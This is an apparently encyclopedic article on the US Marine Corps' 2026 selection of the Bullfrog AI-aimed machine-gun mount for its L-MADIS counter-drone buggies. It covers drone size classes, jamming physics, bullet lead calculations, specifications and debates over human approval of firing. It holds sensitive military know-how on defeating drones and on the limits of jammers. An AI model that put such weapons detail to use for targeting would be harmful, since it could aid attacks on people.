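# The US Marine Corps' selection of the AI-powered Bullfrog gun station for drone defence

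## Cheap drones and the Marines' light air defence system, 2018 to 2025

On 20 July 2026 Allen Control Systems (ACS), a company in Austin, Texas, announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog gun station to help defend Marines against drones. Bullfrog is a robotic mount for an ordinary machine gun, with cameras and software that detect a drone, track it and aim the gun. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Marines plan to fit it to the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System (L-MADIS), a pair of all-terrain buggies that relies heavily on electronic warfare.

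L-MADIS belongs to Ground Based Air Defense (GBAD), the Marine Corps programme for protecting forces from air attack. The Marines once had batteries of Hawk surface-to-air missiles and later the Avenger system, but by the mid-2000s only the shoulder-fired Stinger missile remained, according to Seapower's *Marine Corps Restores Priority to Ground-Based Air Defense*. They faced no credible air threat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and they spent the money on armoured vehicles, artillery and jets. Force Design 2030, the reorganisation that General David Berger began as head of the Corps, made air defence a high priority again because it calls for Marines to operate within reach of an opponent with modern aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. The Marines had cut their Pacific air defence battalion to a single Stinger battery in 1993 and closed it in 2007. They revived it in Hawaii in August 2023 as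 the 1st Low Altitude Air Defense (LAAD) Battalion, with drones among its main targets, as Loewenson (2023) reported in *Marines’ Pacific air-defense unit is back with drone-killing abilities*.

### Drone sizes and two ways to stop a drone

The US military sorts drones into numbered groups by size, and L-MADIS has to deal with the smallest three. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 lb and Group 2 drones 20 to 55 lb, according to Defense Daily's *Marines To Add Anduril, Invariant Systems To MADIS Air Defense Platform*. Drones of these sizes fly at up to 3,500 feet and can reach 100 mph or more, according to Defense News' *Marines want 200m for powerful drone killing machines* (2023). The hand-launched RQ-11 surveillance drone is in Group 1, and the catapult-launched ScanEagle is in Group 2. Group 3 drones can weigh up to 1,320 lb, fly as high as 18,000 feet and reach nearly 300 mph. Iran's Shahed-136,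 an attack drone of roughly 440 lb that dives into its target and explodes, is in Group 3.

Defenders have two broad ways to stop these drones. Electronic defeat means jamming or taking over the drone's radio or navigation signals. It uses no ammunition, but it works only if the drone depends on a signal the defender can interfere with. Kinetic defeat means hitting the drone with a bullet, missile or other object. It works however the drone navigates, provided the shot hits.

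### The parts of L-MADIS

The early L-MADIS rode on two Polaris MRZRs, light open four-wheel-drive buggies. Newer sets use the Ultra-Light Tactical Vehicle, the Marines' name for a later MRZR model. Molinelli (2026) noted in *Deliveries of full-rate production MADIS now underway for the USMC's air defences* that the pair fits inside a V-22 tilt-rotor or an H-53 helicopter. This portability is the main reason the system exists. Its main users are Marine Expeditionary Units, forces of around 2,000 Marines who live aboard amphibious ships and go ashore by aircraft and landing craft. At sea they park the buggies on the flight deck, where L-MADIS adds to the ship's own defences.

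Marines describe drone defence in four steps: detect, track, identify and defeat. *13th MEU Enhances c-UAS Capabilities with the LMADIS*, by a Marine staff sergeant (Virtue, 2026), gives the fullest account of how L-MADIS crews carry out these steps. It describes the set that the 13th Marine Expeditionary Unit took aboard USS Makin Island, which four air defence gunners operate from two vehicles. One vehicle's crew handles command and control and directs the other crew, which carries out the electronic attack.

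The Skyview MPV-3 sensor detects drones at up to 3,000 metres. Gunners can sometimes tell from a drone's radio frequency which size group it belongs to and which signal will disable it. The RPS-62 radar, whose four flat panels together cover 360 degrees, then tracks the drone by bouncing radio waves off it to measure its distance and movement. A Link-16 set, the standard military data link, sends this information to the ship or a command post in real time. Once the gunners identify the drone as hostile, they turn on the MFEW-D, a portable jammer that blocks the radio link between the drone and its pilot.

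L-MADIS also has cameras. In 2019 one of the buggies had a sensor turret, the CM202, with daylight and infrared video that Marines could use to check what the radar had found, according to TWZ's *Marine Anti-Drone Buggies On USS Boxer Knocked Down “Threatening” Iranian Drone (Updated)* (2019). This check matters because a drone and a large bird can look much alike on radar. The 2019 sets had an older radar, the RPS-42, and a different jammer, the Modi. In January 2026 Molinelli listed the same radar with a newer camera and the Modi 2.

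In autumn 2025 Marine Corps Systems Command, the service's buying organisation, asked industry for another radar that would suit both L-MADIS and its larger counterpart. The radar could weigh no more than 500 lb, draw no more than 5 kilowatts and cost no more than $1.5 million. L-MADIS is mounted on the Polaris MRZR, a buggy whose rear box holds 225 kg, or about 500 lb, according to Army Recognition's *US Marines demonstrate L-MADIS air defense system mounted on Polaris MRZR*. Bullfrog weighs about 300 lb without ammunition, so it would use about three-fifths of the box's capacity on that model.

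### From exercises to a permanent programme

By November 2018 Marines were training with L-MADIS at Twentynine Palms, in the California desert. A photograph taken there by Swanbeck (2018), in *Realistic Urban Training*, shows First Lieutenant Taylor Barefoot of the 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit at the controls. Its caption describes a system that can "detect, identify and defeat drones with electronic attack". In January 2019 USS Kearsarge carried an L-MADIS on deck as the ship passed through the Suez Canal.

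The same 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit was aboard the amphibious assault ship USS Boxer when it sailed into the Strait of Hormuz on 18 July 2019. Tension with Iran was high, and a month earlier Iranian forces had shot down a large US Navy surveillance drone. At about ten in the morning, a fixed-wing drone approached the Boxer. President Trump said that it came within about 1,000 yards, ignored several calls to stand down and "was immediately destroyed". The Pentagon confirmed that the drone had closed to a threatening range and that the ship "took defensive action", but did not say how.

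CNN reported that an electronic attack, rather than a missile or gun, had brought down the drone, and Fox News then identified the system as L-MADIS, according to TWZ. Navy photographs already showed one of the buggies on the forward flight deck. Burgess also attributed the kill to the vehicle's electronic attack equipment in *Iranian Drone Downed by Marine Corps Electronic Attack System*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines may have bagged a second Iranian drone*, US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, said days later that the Boxer had engaged two Iranian drones, and Central Command's commander thought the second had probably gone down too. Iran's foreign minister said that he had "no information" about a loss.

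The episode made the system well known, and later accounts often cite it, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works. Neither Trump nor the Pentagon identified the type of drone, and one or two successes against aircraft flying near a ship in open water show little about how a jammer would perform against a mass attack or against drones built to resist jamming.

The Marines had built L-MADIS quickly, to meet an urgent need. PEO Land Systems (2023), the Marine Corps office then in charge of buying ground equipment, reported that by March 2023 it was becoming a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with a settled place in the budget. The budget request for 2024 included $32.5 million for L-MADIS, of which $23 million was for five systems, or $4.6 million each. The $1.5 million ceiling for a new radar is about a third of that unit price.

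Even then the fleet was tiny. In 2023 the set aboard USS Bataan was the Marines' only counter-drone system of their own on the US East Coast, Defense News reported. In January of that year its crew used it to track a mock enemy vessel in the Atlantic, although it was not designed for that. Molinelli put the planned total at 21 pairs, with six for each air defence battalion and three in reserve for maintenance, which implies three battalions. Marine Corps Systems Command expected to complete the fielding in 2028. In December 2025 Marines were back aboard the Boxer with L-MADIS, rehearsing the defence of a contested strait in the Pacific, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Marines test next generation drone defense concepts aboard Pacific amphibious warship*. The 1st LAAD Battalion in Hawaii received its first set only in September 2026, according to Seapower's *L-MADIS Fielding Enhances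 1st LAAD Battalion’s Counter-UAS Capabilities* (2026).

### The larger system and its turret

The Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS) is the heavier version. It too uses a pair of vehicles, but they are Joint Light Tactical Vehicles, the armoured trucks that have replaced many of the military's Humvees. The Marines intend MADIS for long operations ashore and for defending bases, and L-MADIS for units that move by ship and aircraft, according to *PM Ground Based Air Defense*, a page by the Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps. A MADIS pair cost about $10 million in the 2024 budget request, roughly twice as much as the light version.

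For that money the Marines get guns, missiles and jammers. The Mk1 truck has a 30 mm cannon and Stinger missiles on its turret. The Mk2 has the radar and an M134 minigun, a six-barrelled weapon in the same 7.62 mm calibre as an infantry machine gun. Both carry electronic warfare equipment. The guns sit on remote weapon stations, which are powered mounts that let an operator aim and fire from a screen inside the vehicle, behind armour, instead of standing in an open hatch.

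The Marines took two attempts to find a suitable mount. They first expected to use the Reconfigurable Integrated-weapons Platform, a turret by the American manufacturer Moog, but it was too heavy for the truck and made it harder for the crew to get out. In their budget request for 2021, the Marines said they wanted a "lighter turret", according to Janes' *USMC*. Barb Hamby, a spokeswoman for the programme, told Janes that the aim had been to get the system to troops quickly by putting mature components on a new truck, but that early integration problems had forced the office to look for other turrets, command systems and weapons. She still expected a "relevant capability" by the last quarter of fiscal year 2022.

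Kongsberg, Moog and EOS Defense Systems then submitted plans, and in June 2020 the Marines asked only Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, for a final proposal. Roque reported in *USMC* that Kongsberg offered a station with a 30 mm cannon, an M240 machine gun and Stinger missiles. One version of Bullfrog also uses the M240, the US military's standard belt-fed 7.62 mm machine gun. Kongsberg's station became the first with a 30 mm gun to qualify for use on the truck, according to Seapower's *USMC preparing for full rate production of MADIS RWS*.

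The change delayed MADIS, which reached its first unit more than two years after the date Hamby gave. Blackstock (2024) announced for PEO Land Systems that the 3rd Littoral Anti-Air Battalion in Hawaii received it in December 2024. Vander Velde (2025) reports in *Rapid Innovation, Real-World Impact* that Marines at Twentynine Palms trained on the first full-rate production version in September 2025, ending with a day of live firing. The Marines planned for 190 systems in all, with the last due in the 2031 budget year.

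The weight of the Moog turret disrupted plans for an armoured truck. L-MADIS uses much smaller buggies, so any gun fitted to them needed a light mount.

### Whether L-MADIS already had a gun

Published accounts disagree on whether the buggies had a gun before Bullfrog. In his report on the Boxer incident, Burgess cited the Marine Corps website and listed a "direct-fire weapon" among the vehicle's equipment. A gunner points a direct-fire weapon, such as a machine gun or a cannon, straight at a visible target. Seapower later wrote that L-MADIS had a "direct-fire capability", and Army Recognition repeated the phrase. In July 2026, Roaten (2026) wrote in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that L-MADIS had kinetic weapons in addition to electronic warfare.

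Most of the Marine Corps' own descriptions suggest otherwise. PEO Land Systems stated in 2023 that L-MADIS "delivers non-kinetic" capabilities against drones. Virtue listed the components of the set aboard the Makin Island and mentioned no gun. In its 2025 request for a radar, Marine Corps Systems Command listed a direct-fire weapon for each of the two MADIS trucks, then noted that L-MADIS has "different subcomponents and capabilities".

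Dufour's (2021) caption to an official photograph, *Light-Marine Air Defense Integrated System (L-MADIS)*, seems at first to contradict this by crediting the system with both kinetic and non-kinetic means of defeat. But the photograph shows a joint demonstration of L-MADIS and the Stinger missile, which would explain the word "kinetic". TWZ had described the same arrangement in 2019, reporting that Marines could turn to a shoulder-fired Stinger if jamming failed.

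The reports of a gun probably result from confusion between the two systems. PEO Land Systems described the MADIS Mk2, which it called the counter-drone variant, as having a 360-degree radar, a direct-fire weapon and an optical and infrared sensor. Burgess listed nearly the same equipment for the buggy on the Boxer, and he too called it the "Mk2 counter-UAS version". No official description explicitly rules out a gun on the buggies, but together they make it likely that before Bullfrog the crew had only a vehicle-mounted jammer and shoulder-fired Stingers.

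### Why jamming stops some drones and not others

A pilot on the ground flies most small drones by radio. The jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and when the noise at the drone's antenna is strong enough, the receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the ratio of noise to command at the drone is roughly

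(jammer power ÷ controller power) × (distance to controller ÷ distance to jammer)²

If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, a drone 4 km from its pilot and 1 km from the jammer receives sixteen times as much noise as signal, and the pilot loses control. If the drone is 1 km from the pilot and 2 km from the jammer, the noise is only a quarter as strong as the signal, and the pilot may not notice it. Jammers therefore work best against drones that are close to the target and far from their pilots. Radios that hop rapidly between frequencies are harder to jam because the jammer must spread its power over a wider band. After losing the link, a drone may land, hover, fly home or crash, depending on how its maker programmed it.

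Jamming the link between pilot and drone works only if that link uses radio. Some drones are instead controlled through a hair-thin optical fibre that unwinds from a spool in flight, carrying commands and video as light. Both sides in Ukraine use these drones, accepting a shorter range and the risk of a snagged fibre in exchange for immunity to radio jamming. The drones are also harder for an L-MADIS crew to find. Because they send no radio signals, radio-frequency detectors can't pick them up, and the gunners must rely on radar and cameras alone.

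Other drones need no pilot in flight. A Shahed's crew typically enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation, backed up by inertial sensors that measure its motion. Jamming the satellite signal can push it off course, which may save a small target but not a city or an oil refinery. Antennas that reject interference reduce the effect of jamming. On some newer attack drones, software locks on to the target in the camera image and steers the final stretch, so the drone still hits if it loses the link to its operator at that point.

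A bullet stops any of these drones if it hits in the right place, so a gun would fill this gap in L-MADIS's defences. L-MADIS would still need its jammer, because ACS puts Bullfrog's maximum effective range at 800 metres, while the crew can first detect a drone at 3,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 mph covers 800 metres in about 18 seconds, and the gunners must fire every burst in that time. The Marines also remain interested in jamming, and in September 2026 they were urgently buying jammers for their amphibious armoured vehicles (Trevithick, 2026, *Marines Rushing To Equip Amphibious Combat Vehicles With New Anti-Drone Jammers*).

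### The price of an interceptor

Missiles also work against drones that jamming cannot stop, but they are expensive. During the US war with Iran in 2026, American forces relied heavily on costly missiles to stop Shaheds. Sampson estimated that a Shahed cost around $35,000 and some interceptors around $4 million. Iran could build about 114 Shaheds for the price of one of those interceptors. Experts also warned that a long war could drastically reduce the American stock of interceptors. A shortage of missiles is harder to fix than a shortage of money because factories need time to build more.

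Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a drone leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million interceptor is cheap if it saves a warship or a barracks. A machine gun with a range of 800 metres cannot replace a missile that protects a whole city or airfield, but it can take over some of the close-in shots, so that commanders keep their missiles for targets that only a missile can reach. Manufacturers are also trying to make missiles cheaper. In the week of the Bullfrog announcement, Lockheed Martin presented a new interceptor for the Patriot air defence system at less than half the cost of existing ones, though at $2 million it would still cost as much as 57 Shaheds.

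The Marines were also adding cheaper weapons to MADIS. Defense Daily reported that they awarded $200 million contracts to Anduril, for a kinetic weapon against Group 1 and 2 drones, and to Invariant, for a launcher that fires guided rockets at Group 3 drones and anything larger.

### Who picks the target

Guns are cheap to fire but hard to aim at something small and fast, and software can do part of that work. On an ordinary remote weapon station, the operator finds the target on the screen, steers the gun on to it and fires. The newest MADIS trucks have "automatic target recognition and weapon assignment", according to Lieutenant Colonel Mike Billings, the product manager, quoted in *U.S. Marine Corps fields MADIS to 1st LAAD* (Adcock, 2025). Billings said that this shortens engagements and reduces the operator's mental load. Bullfrog's software also points the gun.

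The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, distinguishes three degrees of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. With the Stinger, for example, the gunner chooses an aircraft, waits for the missile's seeker to lock on and fires, and the missile then steers itself to that aircraft. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many Navy ships, works this way in its automatic mode, tracking and firing at incoming missiles that would arrive too fast for a sailor to aim. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with nobody supervising. Israel's Harpy comes close to this. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions and then dives on the source.

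Guns of all these kinds could use nearly the same cameras, motors and tracking software. If a Marine marks one drone on the screen and the software aims only at that drone, the gun is semi-autonomous. If the software chooses among several drones and opens fire while the Marine watches, ready to stop it, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, though an onlooker might see no difference between the two.

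## How the Bullfrog gun station was developed and how it works

Luke Allen and Steven Simoni met in the US Navy, where both worked on nuclear reactor instruments and controls. They later founded Bbot, a restaurant technology company whose first product was a robot that ran along a ceiling track and lowered drinks to tables in a basket. The robot made its first delivery in January 2017, according to *Luke Allen's Webpage*. Bbot did better with its ordering software, and in 2022 the delivery company DoorDash bought it for $125 million, according to Reuters reporter Jeans.

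Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine within days of the sale. Allen soon left DoorDash and, with seed money from Simoni, began work on a gun that could shoot down drones. Simoni told Wired in 2024 that the founders had read that Ukrainians were firing AK-47s at drones and thought, "That's a good robotics problem" (quoted in Tangermann, *US Military Tests AI-Powered Machine Gun*). TBPN Digest's *Allen Control Systems raises $30M Series A* (2025) dates the company's launch to the week of the invasion, but also describes the company as two and a half years old in March 2025, which would mean it launched in autumn 2022. The third founder, Mike Wior, had also sold a restaurant software company in 2022. Simoni became chief executive at the start of 2024, and Wior took over from him in 2025.

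Allen had already built a robot with a gun in 2007, when he was a computer engineering student. He mounted an airsoft gun, which fires plastic pellets, on a wheeled base with a video camera in line with the barrel. He watched the video on a computer, aimed with the mouse and fired with its left button. Allen writes in *Remote Airsoft Gun Robot* that he never worked out how to add crosshairs to the picture, so he had to guess where the pellets would go. He also notes that the robot was not autonomous.

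The earliest Bullfrog in published accounts had a minigun. Rowlands (2025), in *Bullfrog by Allen Control Systems*, recalls seeing it on a turret in the back of a Toyota Hilux pickup at SOF Week 2024, a trade show for special operations forces. By August 2024, ACS was demonstrating a version with the M240 machine gun to the Pentagon. The company named later prototypes Eminem and Bob, the latter after the television painter Bob Ross.

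Venture capital paid for most of this work. In April 2024 Allen Control Systems (ACS) announced $12 million in seed funding, led by Craft Ventures, a firm co-founded by David Sacks, who later advised President Trump on AI. Craft also led a $30 million round in March 2025, which Allen Control Systems (2025) said would pay for more engineers and help it deploy Bullfrog. Mathews (2025) reported in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* that the State of Wisconsin Investment Board, which manages public pension money, contributed $6 million. Simoni told Mathews that ACS relied on private money because it had to show that this new kind of weapon worked before the government would buy it. By June 2026 investors valued ACS at $2.2 billion, after a further $200 million round reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

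ACS sells the mount and the software, and the customer supplies the gun. In autumn 2025 Jeans put the price at around $350,000 apiece.

### Why gunners miss small drones

When ACS announced its seed funding, Allen said that drones can't carry enough armour to stop a bullet, but that aiming a gun precisely enough to hit a small one was "almost impossible". Much of the difficulty is that the drone moves while the bullet is in the air, so the gunner has to aim at where the drone will be when the bullet arrives. The distance between that point and the drone's current position is called the lead.

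The U.S. Marine Corps' *Machine Guns and Machine Gun Gunnery* (2022) gives rounded flight times for the 7.62 mm bullet of half a second at 300 metres, one second at 600 metres and two seconds at 900 metres. Between those values, the flight takes about 0.67 seconds at 400 metres and 1.67 seconds at 800 metres. It more than doubles over twice the distance because air slows the bullet. A drone crossing in front of the gun at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) therefore needs a lead of

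- at 400 m: 20 m/s × 0.67 s ≈ 13 m
- at 800 m: 20 m/s × 1.67 s ≈ 33 m

More exact flight times might change these distances by a few metres. Marine gunners judge lead by eye, in multiples of the target's length. The manual gives a lead of 12 body widths for a soldier running across the line of fire at 600 metres, and six vehicle lengths for a vehicle moving at 60 km/h at 1,000 metres. A drone 35 cm across at 800 metres would need a lead of about 95 lengths, and the gunner would have to judge it with nothing nearby in the sky to measure against.

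Small errors are enough to cause a miss. A gunner who misjudges the drone's speed by a tenth will miss by 1.3 metres at 400 metres and by 3.3 metres at 800 metres. Software can measure speed far better than a person can, but nothing can correct a bullet once it has left the barrel. If the drone accelerates sideways during the bullet's flight, it moves off its predicted path by

½ × acceleration × (flight time)²

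Simoni told Wired that the problem was to hit a drone accelerating at five g, five times the acceleration of gravity, at a couple of hundred yards. The bullet takes about 0.3 seconds to get there, and the drone could move about 2.2 metres off its path in that time. At 800 metres, even a one-g turn lasting the bullet's whole flight would carry the drone nearly 14 metres away. Any gun of this type therefore works best at short range or against drones that fly steadily. Firing a burst improves the odds a little by scattering bullets around the drone's predicted position.

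### From detection to the second burst

An array of cameras searches for drones without emitting any signal, according to Defense Tech Signals' *Signal Brief*, a defence industry newsletter. Other sensors can also direct the mount towards targets. Army Recognition's *US Turns to AI-Powered Bullfrog Turret to Address Growing Threat* reported in 2024 that the software can exchange target data with other companies' radars and command systems. Jeans reports that the mount can swivel 400 degrees in less than a second.

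Neural networks then find and classify objects in the video. ACS trained them on millions of labelled images and claims that they miss fewer than 2 per cent of drones. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the test images, and because a detector can achieve a low miss rate by labelling almost everything a drone, including birds. The rate of false alarms would help show whether the networks do this, but neither Army Recognition nor Defense Tech Signals gives one. To prepare the networks for new drone designs, ACS generates realistic artificial images with labels already attached.

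Recognising a drone does not show whether it is friendly. Defense Tech Signals reported in 2026 that ACS was developing a separate optical system to let friendly unmanned vehicles identify themselves without radio, in under a fifth of a second and from up to 2 km away.

Once the software has a target, the motors keep the gun on it. Sensors called encoders measure the position of each motor, which gives the exact direction of the barrel. The mount can also point the gun steeply upwards. Army Recognition's *US Army Tests Bullfrog Counter-Drone Turret on Abrams Tank and Bradley IFV* notes that a quadcopter can descend almost vertically on to an engine deck, whereas manufacturers designed most older weapon stations on US vehicles for use against infantry and light vehicles.

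Software calculates how far ahead of the drone to aim and allows for wind and bullet drop. ACS claims a pointing accuracy better than one minute of angle, or one-sixtieth of a degree, according to Sengupta in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*. At 800 metres that is about 23 cm, less than the width of many small drones. But this figure covers only where the mount points the gun, and the bullets spread out in a widening cone because the barrel vibrates and no two rounds are identical. ACS also says that the software can predict before firing whether a shot will hit and can recognise when a drone is manoeuvring in a way it can't track, eWeek reported. This would save ammunition when sharp turns make a miss likely.

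The system then presents the target to an operator for approval, according to TechSpot. The operator, who can sit inside the vehicle or work from a control panel elsewhere, presses a button to fire. The motors have to keep the gun aimed at the drone while the operator decides. In five seconds, a drone flying straight at the gun at 20 metres per second comes 100 metres closer.

The M240 version fires 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second. At a demonstration that Jeans described, the gun fired a burst of about half a dozen rounds, which would last roughly 0.4 seconds. A drone crossing at 20 metres per second moves about 7 metres between the first and last shots of such a burst, so the gun must keep turning while the recoil shakes it. The Marine manual calls this tracking. A gunner who tracks a target keeps the barrel moving ahead of it and is ready to fire again after a miss, but finds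 it harder to set the right lead, a task that Bullfrog's software takes over.

After a shot, the mount tilts the weapon slightly and settles on the target again, according to Sampson's description of company video. Sampson does not specify whether the software measures how far the bullets missed or aims afresh at the moving drone. The Navy's Phalanx gun measures the miss by tracking both the incoming missile and its own bullets with radar, and its computer shifts the aim to bring the two together.

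### What cameras gain and lose

Bullfrog searches with cameras, which emit no signals that an enemy could use to locate it. A radar's transmissions reveal its position to weapons such as the Harpy. Cameras can also pick up the fibre-guided drones that radio-frequency detectors miss. Emitting no signals is less of an advantage on L-MADIS, because its buggies also carry a radar and a jammer, which both transmit. To stay silent, the crew must switch both off and lose the radar's 360-degree coverage and distance measurements.

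Small drones take up very little of a camera's picture. For example, an ordinary camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view would show a 35 cm drone as fewer than two pixels wide at 800 metres and about three at 400 metres. A longer lens makes the drone larger in the picture but covers less sky, so the system needs more cameras, or a radar to direct the one it has.

A drone that appears as a dark speck is harder to detect against trees or buildings than against a plain sky. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, Simoni considers targeting drones harder than most commercial computer vision, including that in self-driving cars, because the software has to locate a fast, hand-sized aircraft against a busy background precisely enough to hit it with a bullet.

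Fog, rain, smoke and dust scatter light and shorten the range of any camera. Ordinary video cameras also need daylight. Thermal cameras detect heat and work at night, but a small battery-powered drone gives off little heat. Accounts of Bullfrog refer to "electro-optical" sensors, a term that can cover daylight cameras, infrared cameras or both, so it gives little indication of how the gun performs after dark.

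A single camera measures an object's direction accurately, but distance is harder to determine because a 35 cm drone at 400 metres looks the same size as a 70 cm drone at 800 metres. If the software mistook the larger drone for the smaller one, it would calculate a bullet flight time of 0.67 seconds instead of 1.67. For a drone crossing at 20 metres per second, it would aim 13 metres ahead instead of 33, and the burst would pass 20 metres behind the target. It would also aim too low, because a bullet drops about 2 metres over 400 metres and roughly 10 metres over 800.

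Engineers can measure the distance to a target in several ways. Two cameras set apart can triangulate it, although the error grows quickly as the target gets farther away. A laser rangefinder is more precise, but it emits a beam that a suitable sensor can detect. On L-MADIS, the radar could supply the distance. Army Recognition and Defense Tech Signals both describe Bullfrog's detection as passive, but neither explains which of these methods, if any, it uses to measure range.

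### The four guns

ACS offers Bullfrog with a choice of four weapons that US forces already use. The M240 version has the least firepower and is the furthest along in development. The M2 version carries a 12.7 mm (.50 calibre) heavy machine gun that fires about 600 rounds a minute. Its heavier bullet holds its speed better and does more damage, so this version suits larger drones and longer ranges.

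The M230 is a 30 mm automatic cannon best known from the Apache attack helicopter. It fires only 200 rounds a minute, but its shells are large enough to hold explosive and, with a suitable fuse, can burst near a drone without hitting it. The M134, the 7.62 mm minigun that MADIS also carries, fires between 2,000 and 6,000 rounds a minute. This puts far more bullets around the predicted point, but at the top rate 1,000 rounds last only ten seconds. The M240 would take about 70 seconds to fire as many, which is useful on a buggy that can carry little weight.

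Roaten reported in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the M240 version was the only one in service in December 2025. Defense Tech Signals still listed the M230 and M134 versions as in development in mid-2026, two years after Rowlands saw a minigun on the pickup.

ACS has also worked on a laser dazzler, which Rowlands says can blind a drone's camera at up to 2 km and permanently damage its sensor at up to 1 km. According to Jeans, the dazzler was a prototype in testing in autumn 2025. ACS also licenses its fire-control software separately, so other manufacturers can add it to their own weapon stations.

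### Why the published figures differ

Published specifications for Bullfrog vary widely, and nearly all come from ACS. Many articles also don't specify which gun a figure applies to. The weight given in Khomenko's *US Marines Roll Out $10 AI Gun Turrets to Stop Shaheds* is little more than half that in Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026). The range given in Eric B's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* is nearly twice the one Sampson gives.

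| Source | Date | Gun | Weight | Range | Rounds a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Recognition | 2024 | M240 | under 400 lb | – | – |
| Khomenko | autumn 2025 | M240 | about 165 lb without ammunition | up to 800 m | 850 |
| Rowlands | October 2025 | M240 or M2 | – | up to 1,500 m | – |
| Army Recognition | late 2025 | M2 | 165 lb | about 1,500 m | about 600 |
| Defense Tech Signals | mid-2026 | M240 | – | about 800 m | – |
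| Defense Tech Signals | mid-2026 | M2 | – | about 1,500 m | – |
| Breaking Defense | July 2026 | M240 | roughly 300 lb | – | 850 |
| Sampson | July 2026 | M240 | 300 lb without ammunition | nearly half a mile (800 m) | – |
| Eric B | 2026 | M240, with others as options | about 300 lb | up to 1,500 m, depending on the gun | 750–850 |

The conflict over range is the easiest to resolve, because Defense Tech Signals gives separate figures for the two guns, and the 1,500 metres is for the M2. Rowlands gives that figure for a mount that accepts either gun, and Eric B uses it once as the range at which the gun can destroy a target and once as the range at which the system can detect one. For the M240 version, 800 metres is the better-supported figure. Bullets that miss can travel up to about 3.7 km, so the crew also has to consider what lies beyond the drone.

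The 165 lb and 300 lb figures may differ because ACS made the mount heavier as it developed the design. A photograph published with Roaten's July 2026 report shows a "Bullfrog v2.5", so the company has built several versions. The sources may also be counting different parts. A 2007 briefing published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association, listed the Army's standard remote weapon station at 245 lb for the equipment above the vehicle's roof, without smoke grenade launchers, and 372 lb for the complete system with them. Neither ammunition nor the gun can explain the difference, because both Bullfrog figures exclude ammunition and an M240 weighs only about 25 lb.

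The 165 lb figure is doubtful for the M2 version in particular, because that gun alone weighs about 84 lb. NextGenDefense gives the highest figure, 400 lb, which probably comes from the "under 400 lb" of 2024. For L-MADIS, the safest figure is 300 lb, because it is the most recent and ACS gave it in July 2026 when it announced the Marines' choice.

The rate of fire depends mostly on the gun. An M240 can fire roughly 650 to 950 rounds a minute, depending on the model and its settings, and 850 falls within that range. These are cyclic rates, the speed at which the gun fires while the trigger is held back, and sustaining them would soon overheat the barrel. In rapid fire, gunners average 200 rounds a minute and change the barrel every two minutes. That still allows more than 30 six-round bursts a minute, ample for one or two drones, but heat could become a problem in a long attack by many.

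### Operating modes and early statements on autonomy

Accounts also differ on whether an operator must approve each engagement. In 2024 Army Recognition reported that Bullfrog had semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes, with a human either "in the loop", approving each engagement, or "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. In November 2025 Sengupta called the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop. Eric B wrote in 2026 that it could operate in either mode but an operator authorised every engagement. Khomenko, Rowlands and TechSpot say an operator gives the command to fire.

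These accounts are compatible if the software can carry out the whole sequence and ACS currently sets it up to wait for approval. Brice Cooper, the company's chief strategy officer, gave Wired a similar description in 2024, calling the system "fully autonomous-capable" and saying that ACS was waiting for the government to determine its needs. In the Pentagon's terms, a Bullfrog that waits for approval is semi-autonomous, and one that did not wait would be operator-supervised. It is unclear from these accounts whether a crew could remove the approval step in the field or would need new software from ACS.

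In a quotation given by Tangermann, Simoni explains that hitting a fast drone takes powerful motors and exact knowledge of the gun's position, and that fitting such equipment to a soldier's rifle seemed very difficult. That is a reason to take the gun out of human hands, but it doesn't settle who should decide to fire, so it supports a narrower claim than Tangermann's statement that Simoni's goal was to remove humans from the equation entirely. Mike Clementi, who had worked on defence spending in Congress, told Wired that fully automated systems would be "uncharted territory" because there had always been a person in the loop, though the Phalanx in its automatic mode is a clear exception.

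By March 2025 the company was putting more emphasis on human control. It told Mathews that a United Nations resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because Bullfrog automated only the aiming and humans remained in full control. A few months later Simoni told Jeans, "The future is Skynet, basically," referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said he wanted to supply such products to the government. Simoni also described his public "warlord" character as an ironic way of getting attention for the company, so the remark is weak evidence of what ACS had built, though it is consistent with Cooper's statement that the government's requirements, not the machine, limited Bullfrog's autonomy.

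## Trials and first customers, August 2024 to mid-2026

The first reported trial of Bullfrog took place in August 2024 at Camp Atterbury, a National Guard training base in Indiana. Some reports call it the Pentagon's Technology Readiness Experimentation (T-REX), and others describe the same event as two weeks of live fire. Allen Control Systems (ACS) used both descriptions in one announcement, which refers to "the two weeks of TREX". The Defense Post's *Texas Startup Demos Anti-Drone Gun*, which reported live fire every day, also placed it at Camp Atterbury. The event lasted less than two weeks. ACS dated it 19 to 26 August, while Smith (2024), a reporter for the Indiana Capital Chronicle, dated it 19 to 28 August.

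The Pentagon uses T-REX to look for prototypes it could put into service quickly, and Indiana Guard soldiers operate and evaluate the equipment. The 2024 event included 78 technologies, five of them for use against drones, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Official Touts Progress With Capable, Low-Cost Counter-Drone Systems*. Some went through a full tactical assessment, while others were only displayed. Bullfrog fired live rounds, so it was not only on display, but ACS did not say that it went through the full assessment.

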